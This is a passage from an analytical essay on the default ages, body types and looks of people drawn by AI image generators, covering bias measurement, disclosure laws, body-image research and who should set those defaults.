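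OpenAI also reports an entropy of 0.27 for sex in the newer model. But a split of 79% to 21% has an entropy of 0.74, so OpenAI seems to have calculated a score for each prompt and averaged them. A model that drew only male doctors and only female nurses could score 1 when all its pictures are pooled but 0 when scores are averaged across prompts. The average is closer to what a user sees when repeating the same request. GRADE reports both kinds of score, and FLUX.1-dev scores 0.47 across several prompts and 0.32 within a single one.

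The finding that 86% of the people in DALL·E 3's images were men seems to conflict with OpenAI's 2023 system card, which described them as disproportionately female. The difference may be due to the prompts used or to changes in ChatGPT's prompt rewriting after the early tests. Either way, the 86% figure weakens the impression that OpenAI's default switched from women to men between DALL·E 3 and GPT Image 1.5.

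Another test checks for the opposite mistake, adding variety where there should be none. For prompts such as "the founding fathers", the people in the images had the expected attributes 97% of the time, up from 92% with DALL·E 3. Google might have caught this mistake in Gemini with a similar test.

The card's bias section covers sex, race and skin tone. It has no figures for age, attractiveness, body type or setting, and no error rate for the automatic labels. OpenAI could add age with very little work, because it could reuse the same pictures.

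### Finding the stage responsible

A developer can go further than any outsider by repeating the measurement on *checkpoints*, the copies of the network that it saves during training. The prompts, starting noise, settings and labels stay the same, so a change in the default between two checkpoints comes from the training between them. Here are invented, corrected figures for the nurses:

| Version tested | Nurses who look under 35 |
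|---|---|
| After pretraining | 55% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 61% |
| After preference tuning | 77% |
| Finished product, with prompt rewriting | 79% |

Most of the shift appears during preference tuning. With 200 pictures per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 12 or 13 points, so the 16-point rise is probably real, but the 6-point rise could be chance. With 1,000 pictures per version, the margin would be just under 6 points. Faces from early checkpoints may also be rougher and harder to label, so the developer would need to check the labeling software's error rates at each stage.

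Comparing checkpoints can't separate the effects of choices made in the same training stage. The 55% after pretraining reflects the combined effects of the image collection, its captions and its filters. To isolate the effect of a filter, a developer has to train two copies of the model, one with the filter and one without, as OpenAI did with GLIDE, though small copies might be enough. It also helps to label a sample of the training pictures with the same software used on the output. Teotia and colleagues did this for a Meta model and found that, for some attributes, more variety in the training pictures had not led to more variety in the output.

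A control is useful for separating the effect of raters' preferences from that of further training. Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised pictures for several reward models, but also optimised some for fine detail alone, a target that involves no human choices or training pictures. A developer could likewise tune a copy of the network for fine detail alone. If the nurses in its pictures became just as young as those from the preference-tuned network, the cause would be the disturbance from further training rather than the raters' preferences.

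The effect of each stage also depends on the stages before it. The same reward might add 16 points to one model and 3 to another, depending on the faces each produced before tuning. A developer could use the table to decide where to intervene in this model, but not to rank causes for models in general.

### What developers publish now

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion pictures a week with the company's tools. If only 1% of those pictures showed a person whose age the user hadn't specified, OpenAI's default would determine that age in 40 million pictures a week.

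OpenAI's recent system cards concentrate on pictures that break its rules. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 covers 3,112 pictures made from prompts designed to get round the safeguards. An automatic grader, using the consensus of ten judgements, classed 685 as breaking the rules, and the safeguards caught 658 of those. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI broke the results down into nine policy areas and added significance tests. Violating pictures got through for 1.09% and 1.41% of the hostile prompts with the two new models, compared with 1.64% for the previous version.

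Neither card repeats the 2025 measures of sex, race and skin tone. Difficulty can't be the reason, since a company that can grade thousands of pictures for violence can also count how many show someone over 50. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a newer card, for Images 2.6, and describes it as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance.

OpenAI wrote that the Images 2.5 models learned from "diverse datasets", including public internet material, information from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provided. That description would fit almost any collection. The reports on Microsoft's Mage-Flow and on Krea 2 give much more detail about each stage of training, so readers can make a good guess about which steps might narrow the range of faces. But Krea's team didn't count the people in its model's pictures, so even an unusually open report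 on training can leave the default unknown.

### What the transparency laws would reveal

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the material they used to train a general-purpose model. They must complete the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) before putting the model on the EU market. The template opens with the provider, the model, the types of data, the total size of the data and "other characteristics". The Commission describes the aim as a "common minimal baseline" of public information on its web page for the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to the Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries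 for models already on the market.

California has a similar law, AB 2013, whose first deadline was 1 January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that developers must publish a high-level summary of their datasets. An illustrator might learn where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

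xAI, the developer of Grok, is trying to stop California from enforcing the law against it. A federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues, and xAI asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to reverse that decision on 18 November 2026. The court had published no ruling by 28 November. California's position, as reported in Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, is that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency.

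Even with full compliance, neither law would reveal a model's defaults, because both concern what went into the model and defaults are a property of its output. A reader could not have predicted from a summary of sources how OpenAI's safety filter changed GLIDE's images of chief executives, or how preference tuning changed the share of men in the videos that Cai and colleagues studied.

The summaries can still help researchers explain a default. If a company names a public dataset, outsiders can download a sample and count the faces, as they have done with LAION. A company could also use the EU form's heading for "other characteristics" to describe who appears in its pictures. But counting what appears in a model's output is easier, and a rule requiring companies to do so wouldn't make them reveal trade secrets, because any customer can already do the count with a few hundred prompts.

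### A one-page disclosure

A developer could put the main results on a single page and update it with each release. Unlike a label on an altered image, the page would describe the model's general tendencies, so users could consult it before choosing a model. The example below uses an imaginary product and invented figures. It covers one prompt, but a real disclosure would need a results table for each of several prompts, including "a person".

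| Test conditions | |
|---|---|
| Model | Example Image 3, tested 9 to 13 November 2026 |
| Default prompt | "a photo of a nurse on a break", 200 usable pictures |
| Left out | 6 pictures with no visible person; no refusals |
| Settings | Standard app settings, new account, personalisation off, prompt rewriting on |
| Override tests | 100 pictures per request, with refusals counted as failures |
| Age labels | Classifier with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, checked on 200 of this model's pictures; shares corrected |
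| Other labels | Majority of three people, who did not know which model made the pictures |
| Attractiveness raters | 120 adults aged 18 to 79, half of them women, 40 each from Brazil, Germany and Nigeria; 20 ratings per picture |
| Reference | An invented national register of nurses, except where stated |
| Under 35, by stage | Pretraining 55%, fine-tuning 61%, preference tuning 77%, product 79% |
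| Not tested | Visible disability, other languages, video |

| Attribute | Default (95% interval) | Reference | Distance | Override request | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks under 35 | 79% (68% to 89%) | 30% | 0.49 | "60-year-old" | 61% |
| Woman | 95% (91% to 97%) | 88% | 0.07 | "male" | 97% |
| Two lightest skin types | 72% (65% to 78%) | 55% | 0.17 | "dark-skinned" | 94% |
| Slim build | 88% (83% to 92%) | 35% | 0.53 | "heavily built" | 48% |
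| Attractiveness, 1 to 7 | 4.9 (4.8 to 5.0) | 3.3, from photographs of 200 real nurses | 1.6 points | "ordinary-looking" | 41% |
| Tidy, modern room | 91% (86% to 94%) | None chosen | None | "in a cluttered staff room" | 83% |

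## Effects on viewers and possible targets for a default

A developer who learns that 79% of the nurses in its model's images look under 35 still has to decide whether to change that. One consideration is how such pictures affect viewers. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly with photographs of thin or good-looking people, and some now use AI-generated images of people instead.

### Idealised pictures and body image

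Much of this research starts from a theory that the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1954, that people compare themselves with others when they have no objective way to judge themselves. Comparing yourself with someone who seems better off, or better-looking, is an *upward comparison*. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison*, published in 2023, combines 48 experiments with 7,679 participants, three-quarters of them women and most of them young. Typically, one group looked at enviable people on social media while another looked at neutral content or at less enviable people. Apart from a small correction for sample size, the measure of the effect is:

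g = (average score after enviable people − average score after other content) / standard deviation of the scores

For body image, g was −0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.41 to −0.22. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, there is a 59% chance that a random member of the first group would feel worse about their body than a random member of the second. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

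The true effect may be smaller, because some small studies that found little harm seem to have gone unpublished. Adjusting for the missing studies reduced the average effect across all outcomes, including mood and self-esteem, from −0.24 to −0.18. Most of the experiments also lasted only minutes.

The effect was larger when the other group saw neutral content (−0.27) than when it saw less enviable people (−0.16). This is surprising, since seeing less enviable people ought to make viewers feel better. Perhaps seeing any person reminds viewers of their own appearance. A developer who changes a default replaces one person with another rather than with neutral content, so −0.16 is probably the better estimate of what a new default could achieve.

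Earlier reviews found less harm on average. *Have You Taken the A4 Challenge?*, a study of a Chinese social media trend for very narrow waists, summarises two of them. Christopher Ferguson's review of more than 200 studies found a correlation of 0.07 between media exposure and women's body dissatisfaction, but 0.26 among women who were already dissatisfied. Heather Hausenblas and colleagues reviewed experiments that measured people's dissatisfaction before and after they saw idealised pictures. It rose by 0.03 standard deviations overall and by 0.34 among people at risk of an eating disorder.

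The average effect can therefore be small even if the effect on a vulnerable minority is moderate. Teenagers may be part of that minority, since an older review, *The effect of experimental presentation of thin media images on body satisfaction*, found a stronger effect in participants under 19. The 2023 meta-analysis found no difference by age or sex, but it included few teenagers, men or older people.

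Fitness pictures have similar effects, which is relevant because image models tend to draw muscular men as well as thin women. Taylor & Francis' *‘Fitspiration’ posts may do more harm than good for young adults* describes Valerie Gruest and Nathan Walter's review of 26 experiments. Adults aged 18 to 33 who saw 10 to 100 fitness images or videos had poorer body image than those who saw other content, and the results were much the same for men and women.

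### Pictures of people who don't exist

SmarterArticles' *AI Models and Body Image* (2026) recounts interviews from a BBC report of 4 October 2026 on very thin AI-generated people in social media feeds. Mia Perumal, a 19-year-old student who has recovered from an eating disorder, told the BBC that she had seen many more of these people in her feeds over the past year, and that girls as young as 12 were asking in the comments how to get the same body. She doubted that knowing a picture is AI-made helps, because "eating disorders don't really listen to rationality". Phillippa Diedrichs, a professor of psychology at the University of the West of England, said that image generators default to narrow beauty standards unless someone prompts them to do otherwise.

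The audits support Diedrichs's description. Perumal's account is one person's experience, and it doesn't show whether the picture reflects a model's default or the wishes of whoever posted it. Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026) notes that some fake influencers sell wellness products or services. Their creators may well have asked for a very thin woman, and if so, a different default would make no difference.

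*Psychology experiment compares how real and computer-generated influencers affect women across adulthood* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of 303 American women aged 18 to 74 by Hangrui Tian, Jennifer Harriger and colleagues at Pepperdine University. The women saw Instagram pictures of AI-generated influencers, of real influencers with similar looks and poses, or of houses and rooms. The researchers didn't tell them that any of the influencers were computer-generated. Both kinds of influencer left women modestly more dissatisfied with their bodies than the houses and rooms did. Neither kind changed how satisfied the women were with their faces or how interested they were in cosmetic surgery.

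Most of the evidence on image models' defaults concerns faces, so this result is a reason not to assume that every beautified default does harm. The study also can't show that ordinary-looking AI-made people would be better for viewers, because it compared the 20 virtual influencers, who were chosen partly by ratings of how well they fitted beauty ideals, only with a picture without people.

*Effects of exposure to bodies of different sizes on perception*, which reports two experiments from 2018, comes closer to testing a change of default. Ninety young women did a 15-minute memory task with photographs of other women. The photographs were identical except that the researchers had edited some to make the bodies look underweight or overweight. Women who saw normal-weight or overweight bodies were afterwards more satisfied with their own size than women who saw underweight ones. The second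 experiment found the same in 96 women who were already dissatisfied with their bodies. Without a group that saw no bodies, it is unclear whether the underweight bodies lowered satisfaction or the others raised it, but a developer choosing between two defaults mainly needs to know how their effects differ.

The same experiments raise a possible objection to showing heavier people. Women who had seen normal-weight or overweight bodies also judged their own bodies to be smaller, which might lead some people to overlook a weight problem. The groups ate similar amounts of chocolate afterwards, though one snack is little evidence about long-term health.

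Men may benefit from different pictures too. PsyPost's *Fitspiration images harm body image* reports that body-positive posts improved body image in an experiment with 509 women and 489 men. However, such posts often include a message of acceptance, which a picture of a woman at the beach lacks.

Body size may affect viewers in combination with other features of an image. In *Designed to Inspire or to Compare?*, Lin and Bi (2026) showed 174 American women simulated posts by virtual influencers. The influencer's body shape and visible wealth together affected how far the women adopted the ideal as their own standard. A developer who changed only the bodies and left the expensive surroundings might therefore address only part of the effect.

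Evidence about children is much weaker. *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development* found that Mexican children with high exposure to generative AI averaged 2.1 for body satisfaction, compared with 3.0 for those with low exposure. But unhappy children may use these tools more, or the groups may differ in other ways.

### Labels and retouching laws

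Several governments have tried to reduce the harm of idealised pictures by requiring labels. An Israeli law in force since 2013 requires a notice covering at least 7% of an advertisement's area if editing has made a model look thinner, and bars underweight models from advertisements. Since October 2017, French advertisers have had to add the words "photographie retouchée" (retouched photograph) when software has made a model's figure thinner or heavier. The fine is €37,500, or up to 30% of what the advertisement cost. Norway's law, in force since July 2022, requires a standard official label. It also covers changes to the skin and applies to influencers' paid posts.

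These rules all concern changes to a photograph, so they don't cover a generated image of a woman, which has no original to retouch. France partly closed this gap in 2023 with a law that required influencers to label AI-made faces and figures as "images virtuelles".

Labels inform viewers but don't seem to protect them. YFile, the news site of York University in Canada, describes a review by Sarah McComb and Jennifer Mills of 15 experiments. Disclaimers did not reduce the dissatisfaction women felt after seeing thin bodies, and some disclaimers increased it in women at risk.

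*Filtering Trust* (2026) tested the same idea with AI-made pictures. The researchers showed 296 women ten images of female content creators and told only some of them that AI was involved. Body satisfaction fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them, but the informed women lost more trust in technology. All the women saw AI-made influencers, so part of the fall could come from answering the same questions twice. The experiment also can't rule out a small benefit from being told about AI's role.

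Brooke Bennett, a body-image researcher at Clemson University, told Axios that knowing a picture is artificial might not help, because a woman may still think that other people don't know and will expect her to look like it. Dolan mentions a 2023 experiment that is more favourable to disclosure. Participants who knew that an influencer was computer-generated felt more anxious about their looks than a control group, but less anxious than those who saw a human influencer. The study used only one influencer of each kind, so the difference may come from the two individuals.

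Showing an unedited picture beside the ideal one seems to work better than a label. In a study of 265 women, posts that did this increased body appreciation (*The "ideal versus real" social media posts increase female adults' body appreciation*, 2026). Dolan describes an earlier experiment in which seeing the original photograph along with a disclaimer made young women less accepting of thin ideals and cosmetic surgery. An image model has no unedited version of the nurse it generates, so it could only show a different nurse, which amounts to changing the default.

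### From one picture to a repeated default

These experiments measure what happens after people spend a few minutes with a chosen set of pictures. None of them tests a default, which affects millions of pictures that people see over years, among many other images.

The effect could build up, fade as people get used to the pictures, or shift from how viewers see themselves to what they consider normal. PsyPost's *Repeatedly viewing underweight women doesn't alter women's body satisfaction* describes an experiment in which women looked at bodies of a particular size over a week. Those who saw underweight bodies came to classify fewer bodies as underweight and more as overweight. They also tended to design a thinner ideal body for themselves on a computer, but their satisfaction with their own bodies didn't change.

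Another unknown is what the AI-made pictures replace. The 2023 meta-analysis found that browsing one's own social media had about the same effect as looking at pictures chosen to show enviable people. If ordinary feeds are already that idealised, replacing a photographed model with an equally thin AI-made one may make no difference, but replacing a snapshot of a neighbour with an AI-made model may make some.

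Even a very small effect could matter on this scale. Suppose that 500,000 of 10 million young people have body image poor enough to put them at risk of an eating disorder, and that a default lowers average body image among the 10 million by 0.02 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 21,000 more people would fall into the at-risk range. The 0.02 is invented, and the real figure might be zero. A company with an image app could measure the effect by randomly assigning users one of two defaults for several months and surveying them about their body image, though this would miss the effect on people who only see the pictures elsewhere.

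For now, the case for a less idealised default is that images of thin bodies probably do a small amount of harm to viewers in general and more to vulnerable ones. A separate complaint is that the pictures misrepresent people. These reasons are enough to justify an easy change, but they don't establish what the new default should be.

### One prompt, seven targets

For the prompt "a woman at the beach", a developer could leave the learned default, match a real population, give groups equal shares, deliberately show a wider range, vary at random, match the user's locality or history, or ask the user. The table shows the percentages each option would produce, using England as the real population. The figures for England are rounded from the 2021 census (women aged 18 and over) and the Health Survey for England 2022 (women aged 16 and over).

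| Target | Aged 18–34 / 35–59 / 60 and over | Underweight / healthy weight / overweight / obese |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the learned default (invented) | 95 / 5 / 0 | 20 / 75 / 4 / 1 |
| Match women in England | 27 / 41 / 32 | 2 / 37 / 31 / 30 |
| Equal shares | 33 / 33 / 33 | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 |
| Deliberately wider range | 20 / 31 / 48 | 2 / 28 / 24 / 46 |
| Vary at random | 23 / 34 / 42 | 10 / 27 / 21 / 42 |
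| Match the user's town (invented) | 15 / 35 / 50 | 2 / 34 / 33 / 31 |
| Ask the user | Whatever the user chooses | Whatever the user chooses |

The body sizes are the usual body mass index (BMI) categories, with cut-offs at 18.5, 25 and 30. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A picture doesn't reveal anyone's BMI, so people would have to judge which category a body appears to fit.

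The learned default in the invented example is consistent with the audits. University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes* describes 120 pictures that three generators made from plain requests for a full-body portrait of a female or a male. None showed a woman over 40. If half the pictures were of women, the true share of women over 40 among the generators' pictures of women could still be as high as 5%. Keeping this default takes no work and causes no new mistakes, but older women almost never appear.

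If the default matched England's population, about a third of the women in its images would be over 60, and most of the women would have a BMI of 25 or more. The developer would also have to match how age and body size go together, because excess weight is more common in late middle age than among the youngest adults. Drawing the two separately would produce too many heavy 20-year-olds. The target also depends on the country, so the developer of an app with users in both England and Japan would need a reason to choose one of them.

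Equal shares are less impartial than they sound, because the result depends on the categories. With four weight categories, a quarter of the women shown would be underweight, compared with about 2% in England, which is the opposite of what most people who want more varied bodies have in mind. Merging the underweight and healthy-weight categories would reduce those women's combined share from half to a third.

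For the deliberately wider range, the table doubles the weight of women over 60 and of women with obesity, then rescales the shares to total 100%, apart from rounding. A developer might do this because other media rarely show these women. The factor of two is arbitrary, and the resulting shares no longer accurately represent England.

Even if a program varies people's appearance at random, somebody has to set the range. The table assumes that the program picks ages from 18 to 90 and BMIs from 16 to 40, with equal probability within each range. Lowering the maximum age to 75 would reduce the share of people over 60 from 42% to 28%.

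The invented town is a seaside resort with many retired residents. A local default would suit a poster for the town's swimming club, but it would be less suitable for a resident making an advertisement for customers in London. Midjourney and Google can use the person's history instead, but that history may reflect the old default. Someone who has accepted the old default's images of young women for two years has a history full of young women.

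Asking users is the most accurate method when they have something in mind. But a question about age and build before every picture would annoy people who don't care. If someone skips the question, the program still has to draw a woman of some age, so it needs one of the other targets as a fallback.

### Where the targets conflict

Aiming for realism would also increase variety on this prompt, because real English women vary far more than the generated ones. The two targets start to conflict when the prompt narrows the group. Women at an English beach may be younger or fitter than women in England generally, so a realistic target would need figures for beachgoers. For "a professional beach volleyball player", a realistic default would show mostly young, athletic women, and a more varied one would be misleading.

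A target for millions of pictures is also little help in deciding what any one of them should show. Always choosing the most common value would produce a new uniform default, so the program has to choose at random, in proportion to the target. But a user who receives four pictures chosen this way still has a 21% chance of seeing no woman over 60 (0.68⁴). The program could instead reserve one picture in each batch for each age group. Every batch would then include every age group, but the overall shares would be slightly wrong.

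Historical accuracy limits how widely some attributes should vary, but not others. The prompt "A woman at the beach in England in 1905" calls for period clothes, and today's obesity rates would be the wrong basis for her body size, but she could be any age. To avoid mistakes like Gemini's, a program should determine which attributes a prompt leaves open before it varies them.

Commercial appeal conflicts most directly with ordinary looks. Reuters' *Fashion's AI era* (2026) reports that AI-generated fashion models can cut image costs by 90% or more compared with photo shoots. A swimwear shop that switches to them may still want the kind of model it used to hire, and a generator with plainer defaults could also lose ground on leaderboards. But the shop can ask for a young, slim woman in a few words. A default only has to serve people who haven't said what they want, and a developer can still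 offer a glamorous style as an option.

A wider range won't automatically please customers either. SMU's *AI models in body-positivity ads feels hypocritical; disclosures can help* describes research on consumers' doubts about brands that use artificial bodies to promote real ones. An "AI-generated" label alone didn't restore their opinion of the brand, but adding that the system had learned only from licensed photographs of real people with diverse bodies did. Few developers of general-purpose generators could truthfully say that.

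### Why leaving the default alone is a choice

A developer can't stay out of these disputes by keeping whatever the model learned. A picture of a woman at the beach has to show someone of some age and build, so the model will produce some distribution of ages whether or not the developer chooses it.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar argument about a cafeteria in 2003. The food has to be arranged in some order, and that order affects what people eat even if the manager refuses to think about it. Each apparently neutral target for an image model has the same problem, because somebody has to choose the categories, the range or the country. A developer can defend a target as accurate, fair or popular, but calling it neutral hides the fact that somebody chose it.

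One objection is that allowing something is morally different from doing it. Many people think it is worse to push somebody into a river than to fail to pull them out. On this view, a developer who leaves the default alone merely allows young women to dominate the images, while one who adds older women imposes its own taste on users.

The developer helped to produce the default, so the comparison with a bystander fails. It collected the pictures, filtered them, tuned the model towards what raters liked and sold the result. It is more like a company that sells a car with a steering fault than someone who fails to rescue the driver. At some companies, staff also picked the fine-tuning pictures by hand, so the developer cannot claim that the learned default came from society and that only a correction would come from its staff.

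The objection is right that intention affects blame. A developer who rewarded facial attractiveness on purpose bears more responsibility for beautified faces than one who never noticed the effect. It is also right that intervening can introduce new errors, such as changing a detail the user specified, and that the developer would be responsible for them. This risk is a good reason to test a correction before releasing it, and sometimes to keep the learned default for a while.

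But both points are about which option to choose and how much to blame the chooser. A developer can honestly say it never chose the ages of the people in its model's pictures before anyone has counted them. The count takes only a few hundred pictures, and if the developer sees the result and releases the same model again, it has chosen that default.

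## Who should choose the defaults

A developer has to set some default, but that doesn't mean the choice should belong to the developer. Businesses that build products on the model have a claim to make that choice, as do the people who write the prompts, the raters whose clicks train the model, and governments. People who only see the pictures have an interest too, but usually nobody consults them.

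### Developers and the "opinionated" model

The best argument for leaving the choice to developers is that a good default needs a coherent taste. Krea made this case in 2025, when it released an image model with Black Forest Labs (BFL), the company behind FLUX. BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the model "opinionated" and advertises a distinctive look without the oversaturated textures common in AI pictures. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model*, a summary of Krea's argument, argues that tuning on a mixture of tastes leads to bland compromises, such as simple symmetrical compositions and softened textures, and that a developer gets better default pictures by biasing the model towards one artistic direction.

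Suppose two groups of raters of equal size give three pictures of a nurse scores out of 10. Group A loves grainy snapshots and group B loves glossy studio portraits.

| Picture | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grainy snapshot | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Glossy studio portrait | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Softly lit compromise | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

A model tuned to the average score would give everybody the compromise, which is nobody's favourite. Two models, each tuned to one group, could give everybody images they would score a 9.

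With the same numbers, if there were only one model, an opinionated one would delight half the raters and get a 2 from the rest. Its average would be 5.5, which is worse than the compromise. So Krea's argument supports having several models with different tastes, or one model with several looks, but not making one company's taste the default for everybody.

The argument also depends on how the developer combines the ratings. If both groups gave the compromise a 5, either of the other pictures would have a higher average. If raters only choose between pairs, and the scores predict their choices by the Bradley-Terry formula, the compromise beats the snapshot just 51% of the time. A developer who keeps only the pairs on which nearly everyone agrees would discard every comparison in the table. The reward model would then learn only the preferences the two groups share, such as a dislike of accidental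 blur and perhaps a liking for good-looking faces. This filtering may explain blandness better than averaging does.

Krea (2026) described a different aim when it announced its next model, saying it wanted technology that feels "raw, flexible, unopinionated, and unconstrained". Users can upload pictures as style references, mix them, set how strongly each one counts, and choose how much the pictures in a batch differ. In their technical report, Lee and colleagues contrast this exploration with receiving "a single polished default". But users who don't touch the controls still get a look that Krea chose. The company collected all its human preference ratings in-house, from people who already knew the model's strengths and quirks.

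Guo and colleagues object that a developer who trains a model to avoid certain pictures decides in advance what users can make and gives them no way to dissent. Switching to another product helps only if its pictures look different, and many developers rely on the same few aesthetic scores. Switching also doesn't help a teenager who sees the pictures in a feed and has never used an image model.

Only the developer has the access needed to measure or change the effect of each training stage, so the developer is responsible for implementing a default, whoever chooses it.

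### Businesses that build on the models

A business usually knows what its pictures are for, but the developer of a general-purpose image model can't anticipate every business's needs. A publisher of nursing textbooks may want nurses who look like the real workforce, and a company that sells walking holidays to pensioners probably doesn't want 25-year-olds in its pictures.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, gives businesses broad latitude to set their own instructions. It relies on competition to protect users, on the theory that a business with overly restrictive rules will lose customers. Krea goes further and lets businesses retrain its model. It publishes a "Raw" version of Krea 2, without the later tuning, and recommends it as the starting point for training, so a business can build its own look without first undoing Krea's. The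 licence makes whoever deploys the model responsible for filtering content, because Krea can't do so once others are running it.

Some businesses would rather not use generated people at all. The soap brand Dove promised in April 2024 never to use AI to represent real women in its advertising. It also published a guide to writing prompts for more varied pictures of women, which amounts to advice on overriding other companies' defaults. The promise binds only Dove, which had commercial reasons to make it because it has advertised "real beauty" since 2004.

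Competition does little to protect people who aren't customers. If slim young models sell more swimwear, a shop gains from a default that favours them, though its advertisements may make viewers feel worse. Even customers may not know what to complain about. The Model Spec acknowledges that users may be unaware of a business's instructions. Someone whose greeting-card app draws only young couples can't tell whether the image model, the app's maker or their own wording is to blame.

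These are good reasons against defaults that are hidden or that users can't change, but weaker reasons against letting a business set a default at all. The card company could draw couples in their thirties by default, say so in its settings, and draw grandparents for anyone who asks. A business may also have a legitimate reason to fix some features, such as a mascot's appearance, but it is hard to think of one for refusing to draw old people.

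### Users who ask for an ugly picture

Users have their strongest claim when they have said what they want. Guo and colleagues tested whether image models respect such requests by asking for pictures that most people would dislike. They took 300 captions from COCO and, for each one, randomly picked two to four of 12 aspects of a picture, which included lighting, colour, detail and emotion. A language model then rewrote each caption to ask for the qualities that raters are told to mark as bad in those aspects. The new prompts included requests for broken objects, rough smudges and poor light.

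Ten generators each made one picture from the plain caption and one from the rewritten prompt. Guo and colleagues measured how far the HPSv3 reward score fell from the first picture to the second. A large fall suggests that the generator departed from conventional beauty.

| Generator | What it is | Fall in HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | A widely used open model | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | FLUX.1 dev, tuned further towards general taste | 1.1 |
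| FLUX.1 Krea | A sister model, tuned to Krea's taste | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | An open model | 5.2 |
| The same, tuned with PickScore | Tuned further towards general taste | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana | Google's commercial model | 9.4 |

Both models that developers had tuned further towards general taste changed their pictures less in response to the rewritten prompts than the original models did. In about 64% of cases, DanceFlux's picture from the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than its picture from the plain caption did. The Stable Diffusion model tuned with PickScore also made prettier pictures than its original, but it satisfied the request about as often. Tuning can therefore make a model's default aesthetic harder to override without making it impossible.

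The scores are a rough measure because HPSv3 compared both pictures with the plain caption, so it may have penalised changes in content as well as style. The good result for FLUX.1 Krea doesn't clearly support opinionated tuning either, because Krea started from a less heavily tuned version of FLUX.

The reward models did worse than most of the generators. Guo and colleagues gave them the rewritten prompt with both pictures and checked whether the picture that fitted the prompt better got the higher score. A large language model decided which picture that was, and its decisions agreed closely with people's. HPSv3 scored the right picture higher only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. The figure was 57% for HPSv2.1, 76% for ImageReward and 85% for PickScore. It was 91% for CLIP, which has no training on preferences, and 97% for a similar program called BLIP. The prompts were therefore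 not too hard to understand, and the training on preferences probably explains the poor result, at least for HPSv3.

HPSv3 had the same problem with real photographs. The researchers collected 2,928 contest photographs with deliberate effects such as blur, film damage or extreme exposure, and had an image model make a clean picture of each subject. Although the prompt asked for the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. It gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while polished AI pictures often score 10 to 15. When the prompt described an angry person, it scored the angry face higher than a happy one in only 19% of pairs.

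Guo and colleagues accept that a system "may reasonably prioritize general preferences by default", provided it follows a user who explicitly asks for something else. They dispute that these effects are mostly technical flaws. Of their 12 aspects, they say, only clarity is plausibly a flaw, and photographers blur pictures on purpose too. A product can also serve the minority without pleasing the majority any less. Google's Nano Banana supports this, because it makes attractive pictures when nobody asks for ugly ones and still had by far the largest fall in the table.

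They also worry about "reversed alignment", in which a user whose requests keep coming back prettified may decide that their own taste is wrong and adapt to the model. This is plausible, but the experiments tested models, not people. They also dealt more with light, colour and mood than with the age or build of the people shown. Still, if somebody who asks for a smudged picture should get one, so should somebody who asks for a heavily built nurse.

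### Users who haven't asked for anything

A right to override defaults does little for people who never use it, and research on *choice architecture*, or how the layout of a decision affects what people choose, suggests that many won't. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be an organ donor. The share who chose to be donors was 42% when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when there was no default. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, though the effect varied a lot between studies.

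Researchers give three main reasons why people keep defaults, and all of them could apply to pictures. Changing a default takes effort, even if that only means writing another prompt. People also treat a default as a recommendation, so a user shown a young nurse may assume that is what nurses normally look like. And people dislike giving up what they already have, which could include a decent picture when the next one might be worse.

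None of these experiments involved image models, and image users, unlike organ donors, can see the result before accepting it. A company could measure how much the default matters by randomly assigning each user one of two default age distributions for the people pictured, then comparing the images users end up downloading. If users corrected whatever they were given, the ages in the two groups' images would end up the same.

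Personalisation could help these users only if the program separates their taste from the old default that shaped their history. Suppose 90% of the people a model draws look under 35, and a user keeps the pictures she likes. Of those she keeps, 30% show someone older. A simple profile would conclude that she prefers young faces, which make up 70% of her collection. But the model offered her an older face only 10% of the time. A fairer calculation compares what she kept with what she saw:

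preference for older faces = (0.30 / 0.10) / (0.70 / 0.90) ≈ 3.9

A result of 1 would mean she had no preference, but she was nearly four times as likely to keep an older face as a younger one. A profile built on the simple count would have shown the opposite preference.

The calculation fails if the model never offers an older face. Tastes also change, and an accurate record of what someone liked at 20 can be unhelpful at 30. Cass Sunstein, who has defended personalised defaults in other settings, concedes that they can narrow people's horizons and keep them from learning what else they like. One remedy is to draw one picture in every batch of four from outside the profile, and to let users see and reset what the program has inferred. People who are happy with their profile would keep its convenience, but would occasionally get a picture they didn't want.

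But even perfect personalisation serves only the person writing the prompt. Her taste is a good basis for a picture on her own phone, but a weaker one for an advertisement that a million strangers will see.

### Raters and representative panels

Raters already influence the defaults, although nobody told them so. They are asked to click on the nicer picture, not to decide what age nurses should look, and they are often young. A panel that represents the public and knows what it is deciding would have a much better claim to choose the defaults.

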